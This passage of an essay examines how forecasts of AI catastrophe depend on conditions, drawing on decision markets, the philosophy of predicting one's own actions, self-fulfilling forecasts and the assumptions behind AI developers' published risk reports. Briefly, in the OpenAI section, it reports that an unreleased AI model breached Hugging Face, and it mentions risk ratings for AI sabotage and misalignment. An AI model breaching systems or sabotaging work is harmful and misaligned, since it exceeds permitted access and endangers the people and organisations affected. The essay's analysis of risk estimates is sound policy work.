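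Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, tried this in a real market. Traders knew they would learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, and they quickly bid its contract up to about 90%. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that such prices are badly biased and that basing a decision on them would be a mistake. He attributed the bias to information that arrives after people set the price but before someone decides. Organizers can avoid this by having traders set the price immediately before the decision. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a new market each time they might, with waiting as one of the options.

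*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, accepted the result but called the coin test an artificial edge case. It compared the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a problem for democracies but doesn't prove that elections can't work. In a second experiment, Manifold's traders used a decision market to play rock paper scissors against one user and won 4–3. The newsletter doubted that this was a meaningful test, and a narrow win at rock paper scissors is poor evidence that markets can choose good policies.

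Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs when a low price cancels the bets. If two traders disagree only about what a policy would do in the cases where the market rejects it, neither can win or lose money in those cases, so both will pay the same price even though they expect different effects from imposing the policy. When Dynomight asked Hanson whether he believed that prices in general match the causal probabilities, he answered only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional estimate, and took no position on which kind.

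*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bias remains even if the market makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve such a waste only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts that depend on approval. The market then approves the bull, even though building it does slight harm. A useful bailout could be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming. The argument shows that such beliefs could sustain themselves, but there is little evidence that they do in practice. The essay's main real-world example is a set of internal markets at Ford, where traders were too optimistic about car features, and the essay calls this evidence circumstantial.

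Hanson's defense may be good enough for a board that reads a price and votes a minute later. It doesn't help with most forecasts about AI regulation, where events happen in the order he warns against. For example, someone makes a forecast in 2026 about a law that Congress might pass in 2028, and an incident in 2027 may determine whether it passes.

### Asking about the intervention

One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery imposes the policy. Nobody could learn anything about alignment from the lottery's result, so in the race-or-pace example the answers would be 9.2% and 27%.

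Using a real lottery for a few decisions helps much less. If a coin flip settled 5% of cases, the risk would be 16.6% where developers paced and 12.7% where they raced, so pacing would still look worse. The coin would have to settle about 23% of cases before pacing looked safer. Hanson suggests a more limited version, which randomly rejects 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt. The risk under racing would then appear to be 13.3%, still below the 17.2% under pacing. A reader asked Hanson whether the market would have to be limited to the random decisions, and in this example it would. In cases where the lottery blocked pacing, the risk is 51.3%.

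But markets that pay out only on random decisions are easy to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a case where bets count only 1% of the time, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the remaining cases. A company seeking a government contract could then stake almost 160 times the contract's value on raising its own price and still expect a profit, because it would rarely lose the money. An AI company that opposed a pause would have a similar incentive.

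A survey doesn't have this problem, since respondents can imagine the lottery. But their answers might be a poor guide to a real law, because a pause imposed by lottery would have little public support, and companies might resist it more than one that Congress had debated. Nobody could check their answers either, because no government is likely to hold the lottery.

Forecasters can avoid the lottery by estimating the risk separately within each state of nature. In the example, they would estimate the risk from pacing at 2% if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard, and the risk from racing at 5% and 60%. An analyst would then average each pair, weighting by the probabilities assigned to easy and hard alignment before anyone knows what developers will do. Weighting the pacing estimates by the probabilities for worlds where developers pace would give the misleading 17.2% again.

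This works only if the states include everything that affects both the policy's chances of being adopted and the risk of catastrophe. Alignment difficulty is one such factor, and the competence of governments may be another. With ten factors that can each take two values, a forecaster comparing two policies would have to make 2,048 estimates. The states must also leave out anything that the policy itself changes, such as how carefully companies test their models.

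Stating how the condition comes about is often more practical. For example, "Congress passes a pause in March 2027 by a narrow vote, with no major AI incident beforehand" is a very different condition from "Congress passes a pause within a month of an AI disaster." But a detailed path may be so unlikely that forecasters have little basis for an estimate. In the invented explanation of Claude's forecasts, the chance of a pause without a shock is less than one in a thousand.

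FutureSearch has built a version of this remedy into its AI forecaster. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends a separate tool when the user controls the condition. That tool instructs the model to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, forecast each option separately, and let other people react realistically. FutureSearch says this works when a single person is deciding, has supplied the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant maker with an application to approve or reject usually fits. Congress fits much less well, since it has hundreds of members and can repeal a law, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix its pause example. FutureSearch also offers no theory of why the instructions work, and reports only that the model's reasoning seems as good as a skilled human adviser's.

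Whatever path forecasters choose, they should evaluate every option from the same starting point. If Congress will consider a pause only after signs that alignment is probably hard, it should compare the risks of pausing and carrying on once those signs have appeared. In the race-or-pace example, if the signs raise the chance of hard alignment to 84%, the risk is 17.2% with a pause and 51.3% without one.

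## Can a decision-maker put a probability on its own next action?

An overall estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe includes a forecast of what people will do. This is awkward when the person who wants the estimate is also the person deciding. For example, if a minister can force AI developers to pace themselves and wants to know the overall risk before deciding whether to use that power, she needs to know how likely she is to use it.

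Some philosophers think a decision-maker can't sensibly put a probability on her own next action. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that people who are still deciding whether to do something should not also assign a probability to doing it (an *own-action probability*). Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak form of this thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, people can't be certain they will do something while they are deciding whether to do it. In the strong form, they can't give it any probability.

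The strong form would also rule out an overall estimate of the risk. In the race-or-pace example, the risk of catastrophe is 9.2% if developers pace and 27% if they race. Anyone who accepts those figures and also states an overall risk has implied a chance of pacing:

P(pace) = (27% − overall risk) ÷ (27% − 9.2%)

If the minister says that the overall risk is 18.1%, she implies that she is exactly as likely to impose pacing as not. Rabinowicz notes that if a decision-maker can't put a probability on her own act, she can't put one on any event whose probability depends on that act. The minister would then have no overall p(doom), only the two conditional estimates.

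### Bets on one's own acts

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that bets, the usual measure of a person's probabilities, can't measure probabilities for that person's own acts.

Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with numbers like these. A woman would rather stay at home tonight, but she would go out for any reward above $4. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes out. She would gain $5, so she buys the ticket and goes out. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but she would gain only $2, so she refuses it and stays at home. If the tickets were bets on rain, anyone who thought rain more than two-thirds likely would buy both. Her choice depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so we can't use it to work out the probability she gives to going out.

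Levi reaches a similar result differently. Suppose someone can do A or B and prefers A. If a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $100 if she does A, she can buy it at any price up to $100, do A, and at least get her money back. If betting odds are probabilities, she must be certain that she will do A. But Levi also holds that people can't choose an option they are certain not to take. B was then never an option for her, and a rule for picking the better option would have nothing to exclude. Levi would rather give up own-action probabilities than accept that such rules never exclude anything.

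Both arguments depend on treating probabilities as betting odds. Rabinowicz concludes that we should drop that assumption whenever the offer of a bet changes the chance of the event. Hájek gives the example of falling asleep tonight. He is highly confident that he will, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he would lie awake worrying about it. Offering the bet changes the probability it is meant to measure, but he had a perfectly good probability beforehand.

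Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The woman agrees on a price for the ticket without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. She then has no extra reason to go out or stay at home, so the price she thinks fair can reflect how likely she is to go. He admits that this would almost never work in practice, because people would know too much about which side they would get.

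Hájek also objects to Levi's argument on the grounds that rational people need not be certain they will act rationally, since they have seen themselves make mistakes. Even someone who is sure of choosing the better option may have to work out which one it is.

The betting arguments therefore show that ordinary bets can't measure the probabilities people assign to their own actions, but not that people have no such probabilities. Levi himself says that having them is not incoherent. He objects that they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", a by-product that doesn't help anyone decide.

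### Probabilities with no work to do

Spohn also objected that expected utility needs no probability for the act, which is a better argument than the one about bets. People choose the act whose results they like best, however likely they were to choose it.

Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is no reason to discard a probability. If the woman had good evidence yesterday that she would stay at home tonight, she doesn't lose that evidence when she starts deciding. The probability may even save her time, because she doesn't need to study an option she will almost certainly reject. Hájek adds that the main purpose of probabilities is to represent uncertainty, and people who are still deciding are uncertain about what they will do.

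The philosopher James Joyce argued that a decision-maker must assign probabilities to her own actions. As Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he holds that a person becomes more confident that she will do an act as she decides on it, and that this self-fulfilling belief helps to bring the act about. Joyce needs such beliefs to explain how decisions lead to actions. But he agrees with Spohn and Levi that nobody should argue from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", and he leaves the probability of an act out of the calculation of its value.

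Both sides therefore accept that the probability a decision-maker assigns to her own action should not count for or against taking it. The minister should compare 9.2% with 27%, whether she is 10% or 90% likely to impose pacing.

### What is left of the disagreement

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think much of the remaining dispute is about words. They look for a version of the thesis that both sides could accept, and start from how people answer questions about their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window. You don't search your memory for evidence about your beliefs, as you would if asked what you believed last Tuesday. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about yourself to the question about the weather.

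Decisions work the same way. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding, and she can charge you if you say yes and then leave the toast. Your answer about tomorrow is a forecast, and if it is wrong she can complain but not charge you. If she asks whether you *expect* to order toast today, she is in effect asking again whether you want any.

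A phone with a record of your breakfast habits could calculate a 70% chance that you will choose toast while you are still deciding. Liu and Price accept this, but they don't count the phone as part of the decision-maker, because it has no responsibility for the decision. Someone who calls the person and the phone together an "agent" can say it is false that agents can't put probabilities on their own next actions, but Liu and Price think little depends on which word we use.

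Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* uses an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić to explain why the difference still matters to the person deciding. A would-be runner has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions, so she has a 30% chance of running a marathon. Another runner trains reliably but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to think about her training the way the second thinks about the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her.

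Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper on the Aristotelian Society's website, argues that people can make a decision without setting aside their predictions about what they will do. She considers cases in which people are certain that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose your best friend, who knows you well, tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her. You haven't yet worked through the reasons yourself, so you still have to decide, and you can do so without doubting her. Hieronymi explains that prediction and decision answer different questions. Evidence about your character helps to answer whether you *will* adopt, but however much of it you have, you still have to decide whether *to* adopt, and the child's needs and your own hopes help to answer that question.

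She also distinguishes being certain of something from being unable to change it. A person with a 30% chance of developing an incurable genetic illness can't affect whether she gets it, even though the outcome is uncertain. If she is certain she will accept a job offer, the outcome still depends entirely on her. A factor can therefore be a choice even if everyone, including the person choosing, knows how she will choose. For example, pacing is still a choice for a minister who is known to favor it, rather than a state of nature.

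Hieronymi's examples make it hard to believe that deciding on an action always prevents someone from predicting it. But they are consistent with the narrower claim that a prediction can't replace the decision or serve as a reason for it. Risk estimates depend only on this narrower claim.

### A low estimate as an excuse

A decision-maker can make a bad decision if the estimate she bases it on includes a forecast of her own conduct. Suppose the minister is 90% sure that she will impose pacing. Her overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 9.2% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 11%. She has told colleagues that pacing is justified only if the risk is above 15%, so she does not impose it, and the risk is 27%.

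Her estimate was low only because she was likely to impose pacing, so she has used the expectation that she would impose it as an excuse not to. The space agency head who canceled the rocket made the same mistake with an observer's estimate.

If she recalculates, her decision keeps reversing. Once she decides against pacing, her estimate rises to 27%, above her threshold, so she decides to impose it. Her estimate then falls to 9.2%, and pacing again looks unnecessary. Rabinowicz discusses a similar loop in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who is good at predicting where people will go, is waiting for a man in one of two cities. The more the man leans toward one city, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better the other city looks.

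Thinking more clearly won't get the man out of his loop, because his choice is evidence of where Death is. The minister can escape hers by asking whether cutting the risk from 27% to 9.2% justifies the drawbacks of pacing, which she can answer without estimating how likely she is to impose it.

People can also use the *bad* conduct they expect of themselves as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he does it now, while it will make him popular. White thinks people may not use a failing they expect in themselves to get benefits that a better person would have to give up. But he accepts a case in which Pierre reveals the secret early to avoid letting it slip later, when it would hurt his friend more.

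If a government expected to give in to developers next year, and so gave in now in return for their support, it would be reasoning like the first Pierre. His forecast at least comes true when he acts on it. The minister's excuse is worse reasoning, because relying on her forecast makes it false.

### Later decisions

Most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the decision someone is making now. Levi points out that the same statement can describe an act in one decision problem and a state in another. "The minister halts the training run in March" describes an act for the minister in March. In January, it describes a state that she can forecast, much as she would forecast her successor's actions.

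People often can't decide well without forecasting their own actions. In Rabinowicz's example, the first player in a two-player game can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. If the other player then stops, both get nothing. If the other player continues, the first player makes a last move that gives them both either 10 or nothing. She should continue at the start only if she is more than 90% sure of reaching the 10, and she can't be that sure without predicting her own last move.

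In an invented example, a minister is deciding whether to allow a large training run. She intends to halt it if the model fails its safety tests. The risk of catastrophe is 4% if she would follow through and 20% if she would give way under pressure. Based on how often governments keep such promises, she gives herself a 75% chance of following through. The risk of allowing the run is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. If she used 4%, she would be assuming that she will follow through, which she can't guarantee today.

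The minister should include this forecast in her estimate, but she shouldn't simply accept it. Vavova thinks a poor record is useful mainly as evidence that something will be difficult. A longtime smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support before trying. The minister could ask for a law that halts the run automatically if the model fails. If no such arrangement is possible, she may have to choose a less ambitious option. Hieronymi recommends this to Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy who agrees to write reviews and never does. If he can't get himself to write the review, he should turn down the invitation.

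### Organizations

An organization can decide and predict at the same time because different people do the two jobs. Hájek thinks the thesis is especially implausible for groups. A company's planning staff may need to know how likely the board is to approve six months of safety tests, so that they can reserve computers and hire testers. They can estimate a 90% chance from the directors' past votes, while the board remains responsible for the decision.

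Each director on a board of nine can also put a probability on how the other eight will vote. Her vote decides the outcome only if those eight split four to four, so she should choose it with that case in mind. If she favors the tests but votes against them because she expects the board to approve them anyway, and four colleagues do the same, the board will reject tests that a majority of its members support.

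Separating the jobs also makes it easier to commit the minister's mistake by accident. Suppose the company's risk team reports an 11% chance of catastrophe, which assumes a 90% chance that the board will choose the careful option. The directors may read 11% as the risk of carrying on without the careful option, because they, unlike the minister, may not know where the 90% came from. The team should give the board a separate risk for each option and give the 90% to the planners. This matters because AI developers publish estimates of their own risk, and those estimates depend on what their leaders will do.

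### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People may change their behavior after reading a published forecast about themselves. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, asked whether a public forecast could still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. If farmers hear that the price of wheat will be high, they may plant more and lower it. Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

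Both papers answered that a correct public forecast can exist, because the forecaster can allow for how people will react to it. In the race-or-pace example, suppose alarming forecasts make developers more careful, so that the chance of pacing is twice the announced risk, up to 100%.

| Announced risk | Chance of pacing | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 23.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 19.9% |
| 27% | 54% | 17.4% |
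| 50% | 100% | 9.2% |

A forecaster who announces 10% reassures people, and the risk turns out to be more than twice as high. One who announces 27%, the true risk of racing, frightens some developers into pacing and is wrong in the other direction. For the announcement to be correct, the announced risk, r, has to equal the risk that follows from it:

r = 0.27 − 0.178 × 2r

The solution is r = 0.27 ÷ 1.356, or about 19.9%. An announcement of about 20% is therefore the only one that is accurate once its effect is counted. It leads to a 40% chance of pacing, which makes the risk about 20%.

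*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains when such a figure must exist. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, which requires the outcome to stay within limits and to change without jumps as the forecast changes. In this example, the actual risk is 27% if the forecaster announces 0%, which is higher than announced, and 9.2% if she announces 100%, which is lower. If the actual risk never jumps, it must equal the announced risk somewhere in between.

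If the actual risk jumps at some announced level, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose the developers always pace when the announced risk is 15% or more and always race when it is lower. Announcing 15% or more makes the risk 9.2%, and announcing less makes it 27%, so every forecast is wrong. The minister kept changing her answer because she followed nearly the same rule. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that economic models that are otherwise well behaved can also have no correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

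Several different announcements can also be correct if a frightening forecast makes people behave worse. Developers who hear that the risk is high may conclude that their rivals are racing, and race too. Suppose they always pace if the announced risk is 10% or less and always race if it is 25% or more, and the chance of pacing falls steadily in between. Announcements of 9.2%, 14.3% and 27% would then all be correct. The middle one is unstable, because a forecaster who announced 16% and kept revising her figure to match the resulting risk would end up at 27%, while one who started at 12% would end up at 9.2%.

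Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Savers in a bank run are trackers, since they withdraw money because they expect others to. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits. Forecasts about trackers tend to be self-fulfilling, while those about hermits tend to be self-defeating. Two firms are trackers if each will pace only if it expects the other to. Either forecast about them could then prove correct once a trusted forecaster published it, so she could help decide whether they race by choosing which one to publish. Her forecast would be partly a choice of her own.

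Even when there is exactly one correct announcement, finding it may be hard. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe her. Suppose, in the example with a single answer, that the chance of pacing is really three times the announced risk, but the forecaster thinks it is twice. She announces 19.9%, and the risk is 16.4%. Someone who forecasts wheat prices can learn from such an error and do better next year, but a forecaster of human extinction can't. She could, however, ask legislators and executives how they would respond to different figures.

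A correct announcement may also lead to a worse outcome than a false one. If the forecaster correctly announces a 20% risk, developers still race 60% of the time. If she announced 50%, she would be wrong, but everyone would pace and the risk would be 9.2%. Forecasters who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to exaggerate, which gives readers who suspect it grounds to stop believing them. Publishing separate risks of 9.2% for pacing and 27% for racing gives forecasters less reason to exaggerate. Both figures stay correct however many developers the announcement persuades to pace, as long as it doesn't change how dangerous racing or pacing is.

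## What do AI developers' risk estimates assume about the developers themselves?

An AI developer that reports a 1% chance of catastrophe from its own systems may mean the risk if it keeps every promise in its safety policy, or it may have allowed for the chance that it breaks some of them. Readers need to know which, because one figure can be several times the other.

### Five figures for one company

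The invented company in this table could truthfully publish any of five figures. The first four give the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe within ten years.

| Figure | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no safeguards | The company removes every protection | 12% |
| Risk with present safeguards | Today's protections stay on but don't improve as the models do | 4% |
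| Risk if the policy is kept | The company strengthens its protections as it has promised | 1% |
| Risk allowing for a dropped policy | There is a 30% chance that the company abandons its promises | 3.1% |
| Marginal risk | The comparison is with a world in which the company never built its systems | 0.8 points |

If the company drops its policy, it keeps some protections and the risk is 8%. The fourth figure is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%. Most of it, 2.4 points, comes from the cases where the company drops the policy. Halving the risk under the policy would lower the total by only 0.35 points, while making the policy hard enough to abandon that the chance of dropping it halves would lower the total by 1.05 points.

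A company is most likely to drop its policy when a rival is catching up and safety work is going badly, so the 8% has to be the risk in those circumstances. If the risk team had instead based the 8% on an ordinary year, and the risk under pressure were 15%, the fourth figure would be 5.2%.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one developer's action adds to what would exist without it, so it depends on the rest of the industry. Suppose a company's systems have a 3.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' systems have an independent 10% chance, for a total risk of 12.8%. If the rivals' risk would still be 10% without the company, the company adds 2.8 points. If its customers and engineers would otherwise have gone to the rivals and raised their risk to 12%, it adds 0.8 points. Marginal risk is negative if the rivals copy the company's safety research and would have a 14% risk without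 it. The company then lowers the total by 1.2 points, although its own systems still have a 3.1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

An insurer would want the fourth figure. The company's board should compare 1% with 8% when deciding whether to keep the policy.

### What Anthropic reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports rate several kinds of catastrophic risk in words rather than probabilities. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its AI models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it gave "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

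Anthropic said that it addressed both marginal and absolute risk. Its unusual February definition of absolute risk is the risk across the industry if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This makes the estimate conditional, and the condition is probably false. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the industry's real risk is higher than the absolute risk in the report. The July policy uses the same term for the risk left over after Anthropic's own safeguards, so readers comparing two reports need to check which definition applies.

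Both reports mostly give the second of the five figures, the risk with present safeguards. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers misalignment risk only from current models, along with the ways they could make future models misaligned. These current models include "Model 2", a more capable system that Anthropic uses internally. The August report rated misalignment risk "low", a step up from February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models.

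Even an estimate for present safeguards assumes that the safeguards are switched on. In a February report, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests in real time among its main protections against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the company's August disclosure that 133 million exchanges with contractors had bypassed these filters over eleven months. Anthropic then revised its February conclusion. The lapse may have added little risk, since contractors are presumably less likely than the public to want a bioweapon, but the February report had described protection that part of the company's traffic didn't have.

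Anthropic gives no figure for the risk if it keeps its policy, and the policy's terms would make one hard to define. The company promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. It calls its roadmap of planned safety improvements public goals rather than "hard commitments". Its board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, so a forecaster would have to specify which version the estimate assumes.

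Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress stays level only because AI's help offsets a slowdown from other causes. On November 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably had not. The two statements are consistent because one is about a model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. But a rating of current models can't include a danger that Anthropic expects from future ones.

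thezvi has a low opinion of such thresholds. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, thezvi expects a developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, thezvi expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. If that is right, the text of a policy is a weak guide to a company's conduct in either direction, and a forecaster should pay more attention to the judgment of the people in charge.

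### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI publishes two kinds of report under it. Capabilities Reports describe what a model could do, which is close to the risk without safeguards. Safeguards Reports, which The Decoder describes as new in 2025, assess how well the protections work. Together, the two reports roughly describe the risk with present safeguards. Neither includes a probability of catastrophe or of OpenAI abandoning the framework.

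In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One reason was that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. The announcement also followed the July breach of Hugging Face by another unreleased model. A separate document, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models and only some risks from models used internally. An assessment limited to released models would not have covered the model that breached Hugging Face.

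Google DeepMind also assesses risk with present safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Its 2025 versions require a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The reviewers judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

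The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to addressing developers' future conduct. Companies can choose to use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error that allows for safeguards failing or being deactivated. They also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for judging the risks acceptable would no longer hold. A company that might weaken its safeguards if a rival did so would seem to have to describe that condition, though it could do this without estimating how likely it is.

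### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies have said in advance that their precautions depend on what other developers do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. OpenAI had attached four conditions to it: the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

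Anthropic's position changed more. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety measures. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. But the main text read as a promise to stop if necessary, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

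The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. An appendix now lists what Anthropic promises in three situations.

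| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay as needed until it does |
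| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards if a rival is reckless, while Anthropic's appendix requires stronger ones if its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic's approach gives rivals some reason to be careful, since they can expect Anthropic to match them. But its conditions are hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing safety argument, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

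Such clauses make the risk "if the policy is kept" depend on a forecast of how other companies will behave. In the invented example, suppose the risk under the policy is 0.5% if rivals are careful and 3% if they are not, because the policy then allows weaker safeguards. With a 20% chance of careless rivals, the average is the 1% in the table. If that chance rose to 60%, the average would rise to 2%, even if the company kept to its policy throughout.

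### What company heads have said

Heads of AI companies usually give broader estimates than their companies' reports do. The 25% often attributed to Amodei comes from an Axios event in September 2025, where he gave that as the chance of things going "really, really badly". In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%, including accidents with the models, misuse by people or states, and conflict that AI might provoke. He didn't give separate figures for a world in which Anthropic keeps its safety policy or one in which it stops building models.

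His counterparts have been no more specific about their own firms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke in February 2025 of a 20% chance of annihilation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk non-zero and declined to put a number on it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, came closest to stating an assumption about conduct. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was quite high, but that he was optimistic because people would rally to prevent a catastrophe as the danger grew. Like Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, his optimism assumes a response that hasn't happened yet, and he didn't say what Google would contribute to it.

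Amodei's 25% is compatible with Anthropic's rating of "low" because the rating covers only certain risks from the company's present models, while the 25% covers everything that AI might do in the years ahead, whoever builds it. Since the 25% combines the risk from all developers, we can't infer from it whether Anthropic makes the world safer. A chief executive who estimates the total risk at 25% might believe that it would be 27% without the company, or that it would be 23%. Only the first belief could justify the company's work as a way of reducing risk.

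### If we don't build it, someone else will

A developer that accepts that the overall risk is high can still argue for going ahead. If rivals would build an equally dangerous system anyway, its own restraint would change very little. If it is more careful than they are, it can also use a leading position to do safety research, show that precautions are practical and influence the law. Anthropic made part of this case in February, when it judged that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and staying in business allowed it to do useful things. The benefits in this test also depend on Anthropic using its position well in the future.

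The main objection is that every developer can say the same. Suppose four companies each have a 60% chance of building a certain kind of system, and that once anyone has built it, there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one company builds it is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%, so the total risk is 24.4%. If one company withdrew, the total would still be 23.4%, so each company can truthfully report that it adds about 1 percentage point. The four reports add up to less than 4 points, and someone who relied on them alone would miss more than 20 points of risk.

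The companies are jointly responsible for the missing risk, since it disappears only if several of them stop. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case in 1984, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes nothing worse by itself.

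A defender of the marginal argument can reply that one company doesn't control the other three. If they really will go ahead, withdrawing reduces the risk by 1 point, and the company should weigh that reduction against whatever good it can do by staying. The arithmetic is correct, and it makes marginal risk the right figure for a company choosing alone. A government that can restrain all four companies should use the total risk instead.

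The reply also depends on the claim that the others will go ahead regardless. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are unavoidable only if rivals have already decided to go ahead. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it kept going while the others paced themselves. Rivals may also react to what a company does, so a marginal estimate needs to account for how they would respond, but these arguments usually treat rivals' behavior as fixed. Even if a rival would certainly build the same system a year later, the company would still bring the danger forward by a year, which others could have spent on safety.

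Anthropic has adopted some protections against misuse of the argument that its marginal share of the risk is small. If it judges that the industry's risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it has to explain how its rivals compare, what good its continued work does and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal share is small.

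These rules make the reasoning visible but don't limit how much risk a company may justify this way. The February definition of absolute risk helps more with the arithmetic. In the example with four companies, each would have to report the risk if all four behaved as it does, which is 24.4% instead of 1 percentage point. But the definition gives the wrong total when companies differ. If one company's practices would cut the chance that a finished system causes a catastrophe from 25% to 10% if all four adopted them, that company would report an absolute risk of 9.7%. The real total could still be almost 24% if the other three didn't change their practices.

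### What outside assessors can check

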